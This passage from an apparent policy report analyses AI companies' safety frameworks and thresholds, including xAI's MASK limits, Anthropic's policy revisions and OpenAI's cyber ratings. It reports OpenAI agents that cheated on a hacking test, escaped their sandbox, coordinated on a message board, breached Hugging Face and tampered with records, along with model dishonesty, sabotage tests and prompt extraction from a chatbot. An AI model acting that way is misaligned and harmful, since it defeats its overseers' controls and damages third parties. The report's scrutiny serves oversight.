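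Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they more often described weakenings vaguely. Zhu gives a p-value of 0.022 for the strict gap, but the test treats every change as independent, and Zhu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that changes cluster within revisions. The gap goes the same way in seven of the eight pairs, which is stronger evidence, although some pairs contain only a handful of strengthenings.

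Zhu doesn't infer that anyone hid anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be proudest of the new parts.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the codebook and was the only person to code the documents. A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, then had the model repeat the coding three times from scratch and re-examined every row on which a repeat disagreed. This moved 80 changes from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, and the strict rate from 67% to 64%.

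Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material, at 0.94 and 1.00. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate. On the sample, the models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

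No second person has checked any of this, and the coders are models from one family, so they may miss the same things. Anthropic makes those models, and two of the traced pairs are revisions of its own policy. The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. Counting by section instead of by commitment gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. The safest conclusion is that companies leave roughly half or more of their material changes unclear to someone who reads only the companies' own account.

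### Two numbers at xAI

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework with two numerical "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model's dishonesty rate had to be less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions. Its answer rate on restricted biology and chemistry queries had to be less than 1 in 20 in an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

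MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one scenario, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model the same question without the role. xAI counts a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so dodging the question doesn't count as dishonesty.

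| | Dishonesty under 1 in 2 | Answer rate under 1 in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Public | Internal |
| Can an outsider repeat it? | Yes, with access to the model | No |
| Conditions left open | System prompt, reasoning on or off | Whether it covers attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Link to catastrophic harm | Weak | Fairly direct |

xAI reported MASK scores in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

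| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version of MASK |

Two of these models exceeded the limit, at least in some settings. None of the five cards shows the score next to the limit, so readers have to open the framework to see this.

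The 50% limit and Grok 4's score of 43% carry the same date, so an outsider can't rule out that xAI chose the limit after seeing the score. A dated deposit is meant to solve this problem.

Six days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9%. xAI said it intended the model for coding and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". But xAI also wrote in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. The framework made no exception for coding models. It had a general escape clause, under which the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified, but xAI didn't invoke it in the card.

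xAI found that adding a short instruction to be truthful cut Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it. xAI's deployed system prompt had no such instruction. A developer could therefore lower the score substantially by adding a few lines of text, and the limit doesn't specify whether the test may include them.

Grok 4.1's result of 49% on 1,000 questions happens to match the invented example used earlier to explain sampling error. It passes if the limit "on MASK" covers only those questions, as the wording most naturally suggests, but it would fail with the 5% guard band. xAI compared Grok 4.20's 27% with Grok 4's 43% and called the new model significantly more honest, but did not explain how it had modified the test.

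None of the five cards gives a result by name for the limit on restricted queries, which makes it harder to track. The closest figures are for Grok 4.1. xAI reported that the model's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. With prompt injection, a technique for bypassing safeguards, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests. The filter therefore meets the limit on plain requests but not on those using prompt injection, although the model might still refuse some of the requests the filter misses.

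Mistakes in an internal test can also go unnoticed. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that the refusal results in earlier cards covered only English prompts, although it had described the test as multilingual. xAI deserves credit for the correction, but nobody outside the company could have found the error by rerunning the test.

### A checkable number for the wrong thing

AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful model pursues goals its developer doesn't want. A model with hidden goals would have reason to answer honestly in a test, and the marketing-assistant scenario mostly measures whether a model follows its instructions. xAI somewhat supported that reading by suggesting that Grok 4.20's better score might come from improved instruction-following. Even if MASK measured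 the right thing, a 50% limit would allow a model to lie in nearly half of the scenarios.

This criticism seems right, so passing the MASK test was weak evidence of safety. The number still had some value, because anyone who read two short documents could see that xAI had exceeded its own limit within a week. The limit on restricted queries concerns a more serious danger, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether xAI met it.

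xAI (2025) kept both limits in the version of December 2025 and added a statement that the framework complied with California's new law. Grok 4.20 was well under the MASK limit, so the scores that exceeded it all date from before that law took effect.

The version of xAI's framework effective from 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) no longer contains any numerical acceptance threshold and doesn't name the MASK benchmark. xAI now applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with "a margin of security", but discloses neither the criteria nor the size of the margin. The framework refers to risk tiers without listing them. The final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

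The new text is stricter in one respect. It drops the clause about benefits outweighing risks, and xAI promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But xAI decides what is acceptable, so an outsider would find it very hard to show a breach. Zhu counted 44 material changes in this revision, 24 of which weakened the framework, and found no account of any of them.

xAI still uses some form of the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which carries the name the company adopted after joining SpaceX, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". The changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records corrected MASK results five days after the card's original date. Readers can now compare a score with earlier models, but the company no longer commits to any limit on it.

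### Anthropic's restructured policy

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this commitment with a promise to act promptly to reduce interim risk if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 4,700 words, and Zhu found no mention of that change in it.

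The largest revision came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to pause training a model that matched the capabilities of one requiring stronger security, if that security wasn't in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances, and separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

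Anthropic said that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the industry needed to address some risks together. It chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels at which the old promises would have applied.

The new pause condition is harder for outsiders to check than the old one, because it depends on Anthropic's forecast of whether a competitor will soon catch up, which involves other companies' unreleased models. Other changes are less clear-cut. The old policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of further improvements. The new one requires a risk report every three to six months. Zhu codes this as a weakening, but a late report is visible to outsiders, who can't measure effective compute.

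Anthropic's explanation ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent under the strict reading, and 27 of those were silent even under the lenient one. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document.

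Anthropic has been more transparent about the smaller revisions. It has published four more versions, up to 3.4 in July 2026, each with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu traced the move from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, of which four weakened the policy and one added to it. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear. Version 3.4 revised the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic changed the matching threshold in its separate compliance document in June and July, but it has withdrawn that document's earlier versions, so readers can see a summary of the changes but can't compare the texts.

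### How much flexibility developers need

Developers have good reasons to keep their thresholds open to revision, since tests go out of date or, as MASK arguably did, turn out to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, and they suggest that current frameworks work better for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

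Competition is another reason, because a developer that pauses alone while its rivals continue bears the whole burden and may not reduce the danger much. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to each other, all their standards can fall. Terms that depend on rivals are also harder to verify. To predict whether Anthropic would pause, an outsider now has to guess what Anthropic believes about its competitors.

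These arguments are better reasons to change a threshold than to remove it. xAI promised in both of its 2025 frameworks to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but then removed the two it had. It could have replaced MASK with a better test and set a review date for the new limit. Vague wording also causes problems for the developer, as the dispute over OpenAI's framework shows.

The need for flexibility is an even weaker reason for not describing changes, since a company can describe a change and still make it. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline would also satisfy this duty, and software can produce one in seconds from two versions of a file. It wouldn't show which edits matter, as Zhu admits, but it would show them all. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from companies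 that signed the Code of Practice, so it could make these comparisons itself without a new law.

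## Two disputes over whether OpenAI met its own criteria

Twice in 2026, outsiders accused OpenAI of reaching a cybersecurity threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) without doing what the framework then required. OpenAI rejected the first accusation in February and didn't directly answer the second in July.

The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also needs them during development. To rate a model, staff run automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI fixed in advance, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The pass marks don't bind the committee, because a rating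 also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so this is grade 3 self-certification, with OpenAI in all three roles.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework defines a High model as one that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

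OpenAI based GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications called CVE-Bench, and simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. It was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because nobody defends the simulated networks. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. OpenAI rated the model High anyway because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough, which has the same effect as a guard band on the cautious side of the threshold.

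Caution made sense because some of the margins were small. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, which it had found lacking in the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. That model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which is within sampling error. The change on the simulated networks was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12.

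A High rating in cybersecurity requires a set of safeguards, including one against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI also broke SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

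| Text or party | Position on the misalignment safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| Framework, safeguards listed for High cybersecurity | Required "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy |
| Framework, risk described in the same row | A model could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Framework, separate entry on long-range autonomy | Calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any area |
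| System card | The wording is "ambiguous"; OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Midas Project | The High rating is enough to require them |
| OpenAI's spokesperson | The model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without a person directing them.

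The framework's layout gives OpenAI's reading some support. Each row of its table describes a threshold, the associated risk, and "risk-specific" safeguards. If the misalignment risk exists only in models that can act alone for long periods, a model that can't doesn't need a safeguard against it. But the requirement doesn't include this condition, and two other passages count against inferring it.

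The separate entry on long-range autonomy already requires a misalignment report when an autonomous model is High in any area. Under OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity row largely repeats that rule, and it's hard to see why only that row would. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI would have to argue for it in a written safeguards report.

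OpenAI would have struggled to write that report. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only afterwards, wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was much better at sabotage than earlier models, though the exercises were short and the testers had told it to sabotage something. Neither result shows long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, but both make it harder to rule out.

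OpenAI therefore treated the model's cyber capability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but treated its autonomy as absent because the model hadn't demonstrated it. Either approach is defensible, but the framework doesn't specify which one to use. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious approach to autonomy too, the safeguards would have been required on both readings, and the ambiguity wouldn't have mattered.

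Some outsiders thought the text was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Ten months before the dispute, a forum post called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had mentioned in passing that cybersecurity was the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards, so the dispute could not have influenced that reading.

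The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. SB 53 allowed OpenAI to amend the framework, which would have left a dated record of the old and new rules. Instead, OpenAI explained its intended meaning in a system card note and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan.

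### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they escaped an isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in its software, reached the internet, and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, took part, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

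Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, one about finding and exploiting unknown flaws and the other about carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that Calvin thought the research model appeared to meet the definition. So did Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried several lines of attack and chained together multiple unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. But Johnston also saw room for doubt, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels"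 and the breach may not have used the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

| Condition | Wording | The July breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits | Working exploits for unknown flaws | Met |
| Exploits | "of all severity levels" | Unclear |
| Exploits | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Doubtful, since the agents exploited unknown flaws in only a few systems |
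| Exploits | "without human intervention" | Met |
| Whole attacks | "end-to-end novel strategies" | End to end, but arguably not novel |
| Whole attacks | "hardened targets" | Met, by OpenAI's description |
| Whole attacks | "only a high level desired goal" | Probably met, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |

Johnston's doubt affects only the condition on exploits, and a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical. The case for a Critical rating is stronger under the condition on whole attacks. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's wording. The framework also gives attacks that use new zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) as an example of novel operations, and the agents used several such flaws.

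One reasonable objection is that the agents got in partly with passwords and access keys left exposed on the internet, which makes the target look less hardened. Another is that OpenAI compared their behaviour with that of ordinary human attackers. A third is that the definition refers to what "a model" can do, while hundreds of agents carried out this attack together, and METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. But the framework requires OpenAI to test a model with the best available supporting software, so a coordinated group of agents probably counts.

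OpenAI has also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That is relevant to how dangerous those products are but not to the rating, because the framework bases ratings on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what an attacker could get out of it.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the "first model we are designating at this level". So OpenAI had never designated the research model Critical, and neither post explains why.

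The evidence for Astra may have been stronger. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, including one that took full control of the operating system. This is closer to "all severity levels" than what the agents did in July. But OpenAI had started taking precautions with Astra as soon as preliminary results left it unable to rule out Critical. It is difficult to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical for a model that had just broken into another company.

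### What a Critical rating would have changed

By 25 July, OpenAI had ended all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Because it did so in response to the incident rather than a Critical rating, the framework did not require it to specify adequate safeguards before developing the model further.

Astra shows how OpenAI applies that condition. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training and testing. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Whether this counts as "halt further development" depends on when the halt had to begin and what the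 safeguards had to achieve, and the framework lets OpenAI decide both.

OpenAI also had no standard ready for Critical safeguards. In the 2025 text, it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it released the model two days later. The new safeguards may well be good. They include monitoring that can interrupt the model, and in simulations of the July test Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. But OpenAI chose the standard and judged Astra against it within a few weeks.

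### Evidence that the test score missed

The test that led to the breach measures how many hacking tasks a model can solve. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that broke out were mostly stuck on tasks that would count as failures, so the score would have left out the best evidence of what they could do.

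OpenAI also missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late June, agents exploited an unknown flaw to take over a piece of shared software in the test environment. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI found the takeover on 5 July, fixed what it could, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Staff handled these events as security faults, but the events were also evidence that a model could find and use unknown flaws on its own, which is part of the definition of Critical.

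### No outside judge

METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on the outside assessment of the July breach. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR also disclosed that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing decisions.

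The assessment gives outsiders a much better account of what the agents did and why. But the questions METR describes cover how the agents collaborated, reasoned and tampered with records, not whether the model was Critical. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking that report was outside its remit. So although the breach was investigated independently, only OpenAI rated the models.

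A California court or the Attorney General could rule on whether OpenAI followed its framework, but the relevant document has changed since February. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53. The new framework's highest cyber tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but the tiers don't include the promise to halt development or the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. Long-range autonomy is now part of the tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls "exploratory". The document covers unreleased models only "in some cases", so it may not have applied to the research model.

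In the new document, OpenAI gives its cautious rule as an example, saying that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is an improvement on the 2025 text, and critics could cite it in a future dispute. But OpenAI doesn't promise to do this every time, and the final determination still reflects "a holistic judgment".

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes OpenAI's later process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them. These checks are better than the earlier ones but still internal to OpenAI.

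### What two cases can show

The disputes show that a developer can publish a detailed threshold and still leave open whether it has been met. In February, the criteria lacked a test for autonomy and a rule for handling uncertainty. In July, there was plenty of evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for comparing it with the definition. Better drafting would have fixed part of the February problem but helped less in July, because even a precise definition needs someone to apply it.

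Two cases can't show how often this happens, or whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Calvin and Johnston criticised the company both times, and both work for groups that campaign on AI safety, so their criticisms aren't independent samples of outside opinion. The cases also don't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Its reading in February was the weaker one, but the text does contain the words "in conjunction with", and a company can honestly find its own rules ambiguous, even when the timing suits it.

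The cases came to light partly because OpenAI publishes so much. The Midas Project based its complaint on the framework and the system card, and OpenAI itself wrote the note that called the wording ambiguous. In July, critics could compare the breach with a public definition. A similar complaint against xAI would be much harder to make now that xAI's acceptance criteria are secret. A regulator that ranked companies by the number of such disputes would therefore penalise the ones that publish the most.

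## Trials of certification on working AI systems

An OpenAI committee rated the company's models, and outsiders could only argue about the wording. Some research teams have tried a more procedural approach. They assess a working AI system with a questionnaire or an automated pipeline and publish the steps along with the verdict. These trials are small, and in most of them the same team designed the method, chose the pass marks and applied them.

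### Facial emotion recognition

RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer, shows a film whose plot depends on the viewer's facial expression. A webcam takes the viewer's picture, and a small neural network labels the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify this component in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*. They chose it partly because its code was open and partly because the EU's AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk.

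One trial used the *AI Assessment Catalog*, a long questionnaire from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The assessor first rates how much harm a failure could do in each of six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area that carries enough risk, the assessor sets objectives, picks criteria for meeting them, lists the measures taken and judges whether they suffice. Fraunhofer IAIS presents the catalogue as a guideline for turning abstract standards into criteria for a particular application, so the assessor has to set any pass mark.

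RIOT carried medium risk in four of the six areas, and the team examined two of these, reliability and fairness. It failed on fairness because nobody had defined a metric or the groups to compare. Its reliability could have been certified with better testing and documentation, but the software's developers had moved on to other work. The same three researchers therefore rebuilt the network, improved it and assessed it again in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026).

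| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its predictions | 27% | 78.7% |

The original model's confidence was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. The 2025 assessment missed this because it relied on documentation, and the catalogue does not require the assessor to examine code. This is the study's best argument for testing a system instead of reading about it. The improved model may be overconfident. If 78.7% is its average confidence over all test images, that is about ten points above its accuracy, but the assessment treats the increase in confidence only as an improvement. The two models' accuracy figures are also not fully comparable, because the team added a third collection of photographs and halved the number of calm faces between the two measurements.

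Autischer and colleagues then report that 68.19% "exceeds the 60% minimum threshold". They don't explain where the 60% came from or when they chose it, and the 2025 assessment had no such figure. They may well have fixed it in advance. But with any minimum between 54% and 68%, the old model would have failed and the new one would have passed, and readers can't rule out that they chose 60% for that reason.

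The researchers set no numerical limit for differences in accuracy between groups. The model was right for 69.8% of women and 66.2% of men, a gap of 3.56 points. By race, the largest gap was 7.85 points, with nearly 70% for Caucasian faces and 62% for African-American ones. The researchers called both gaps acceptable. Accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more photographs of older people, and they argue that older people aren't the installation's main audience, though they would want the problem fixed before certifying the model for other uses. The final assessment still describes the gaps as within acceptable bounds "across all tested categories". The 60% minimum for accuracy evidently applied only to the average.

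The fairness figures also depend on a second AI model. The photographs came without demographic labels, so the team used a program called FairFace to estimate each person's gender, race and age. Its mistakes would put some people in the wrong group.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their own system, that an independent certifier would provide additional validation, and that they skipped the other two medium-risk areas for lack of time. They also accept that completing the catalogue doesn't satisfy the AI Act. Since they have published the code and both models, an outsider should be able to recompute the accuracy and the gaps. This is still a grade 3 self-certification, and an outsider can't tell from the code why 60% was enough.

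### A control as a record

One remedy is a format that requires a reason for each threshold. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado et al., 2026) adapts OSCAL, a language that the US standards agency NIST developed for writing security requirements and test results as structured files. The US government's scheme for approving cloud services already uses OSCAL. The paper adds 16 fields for AI, including the metric, the threshold, the justification for the threshold, the criterion for accepting any remaining risk, and a reference to any consultation with the people affected.

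They tried it on a model that predicts whether a loan applicant is a good credit risk, using a public set of 1,000 German applicants. Simplified, the record for one check looks like this:

```
Control       gender balance in the credit data
Metric        disparate impact (ratio of the groups' rates)
Pass if       at least 0.80
Reason        US four-fifths guideline, 1978
Applies at    training
On failure    block
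Linked risk   R-042

Result        0.818
Finding       satisfied
```

Someone writes the upper part, the policy, before the run and stores it with the model's source code. The software adds the lower part. If a check fails, the software also opens a risk entry and a repair task, and "block" stops the training run. Each run stores a fingerprint of the data and a list of the software used, so an auditor can tell whether two results came from the same inputs.

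The reason field is the most useful addition, even though the reason in this entry isn't very convincing. It cites the four-fifths guideline, which is an American rule about hiring, but the model scores credit under EU law. An outsider can raise this objection only because the record includes the source.

The policy had five checks, three on the data and two on the trained model.

| Check | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
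| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance of good and bad risks in the data | 0.429 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender ratio in the data | 0.818 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio in the data | 0.286 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's predictions | 0.012 | Under 0.10 | Pass |

Some of these pass marks are hard to defend. The pass mark for accuracy is 70%, about what a program would score by approving everybody, since the data contain 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. The limit is 0.50 for the age check and 0.80 for the gender check, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. The data still failed the age check. Before training, the team weighted the applicants so that gender and credit outcome looked unrelated in the data, which kept the gender gap in the predictions small. The weighting did nothing about age, and neither check on the trained model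 covers age, so someone who read only the trained model's results would see no failures.

The gender check is in doubt. The results table gives the ratio as 0.818, but the text reports rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail the four-fifths guideline. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Since only 300 of the 1,000 applicants are bad risks, rates near 30% must be the shares of women and men labelled as *bad* risks, whereas the guideline compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. About 65% of the women and 72% of the men are good risks, a ratio of 0.90. The same data therefore give a narrow pass, a narrow fail or an easy pass, depending on how the ratio is defined, and the record gives that definition in only two words.

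Cilla Ugarte and colleagues checked their files against NIST's official template, which confirms that a file is structured correctly but can't catch an error like this. Other OSCAL software can also ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so a reader using an ordinary tool might never see the reason for a threshold.

The second trial applied the format to a downloaded model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software made 37 evaluations, covering accuracy measures by patients' age and gender, but the paper reports none of the values or thresholds. The trial shows that the software can run on a very different model, but not whether that model is good enough. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software. The credit policy and scripts are public, so outsiders can at least rerun the credit trial.

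### Compliance tests in the release pipeline

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) write 43 criteria for the AI Act's technical requirements as tests that run each time a team releases a generative AI system. Some tests keep running while the system is in use. They aim to record every threshold as a declared input with a justification, so that an auditor can contest it.

The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, for example, and they turn this into a formula for the share of attacks a system must withstand:

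required rate = the larger of (the floor) and (the claimed rate − the tolerance)

The claimed rate is the one in the provider's technical documentation. The tolerance is how far the provider will let performance fall below that claim, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, an official standard. The system must reach the claimed rate minus the tolerance, or the floor if that is higher. With a floor of 80% and a tolerance of 5 points, a provider that claims 92% must reach 87%, and one that claims 84% must reach 80%. A provider can make the test easier by claiming less, but only down to the floor, so the floor matters most. Until a standard exists, the provider chooses the benchmark that sets the floor.

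In a trial on a chatbot that gave regulated advice, attackers extracted its hidden instructions 23% of the time and obtained prohibited advice 8% of the time. Paul and Nandy report that both results breached the threshold. If the same threshold applied to both, it must have required the chatbot to resist more than 92% of attacks. They don't give the values they used, so readers can't check the derivation, which the framework is supposed to expose.

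Other criteria depend on choices that are easy to miss. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily responses, and the pipeline flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means finding at least one bad response when 5% are bad, 59 reviews a day are enough, and 50 would find one 92% of the time. If it means estimating the rate of bad responses to within 5 points, the team needs about 380. The paper doesn't give the number the pipeline required.

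The test for biased advice varies the user's apparent age, income or origin, and the chatbot passes if no measured feature of its answers differs significantly. This test has a different weakness, which is that a smaller version is easier to pass, as in the weapons study by Gupta and colleagues. The trial's test used 500 queries and did find differences in three of eight features.

The main result is a comparison with manual audits of two company systems, the chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The auditors had found eight problems in the first and four in the second, and the pipeline found all twelve. On the chatbot, the pipeline took 18 hours of work, including 14 of human review, against 72 for the manual audit. That would be a large saving if it holds up, but the paper doesn't report whether the pipeline raised false alarms or whether the criteria were final before anyone saw the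 auditors' findings. Outsiders can't rerun the tests because both systems are private and unnamed.

Automation did best at detecting changes made between assessments, which periodic audits handle badly. The chatbot drew its answers from a document library that the company rebuilt every week without reassessing the system. Over three rebuilds, its rate of false answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The pipeline detected the first rebuild by comparing a fingerprint of the library with the one from the last assessment. A quarterly auditor would probably have found the change much later.

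### An approval gate for AI agents

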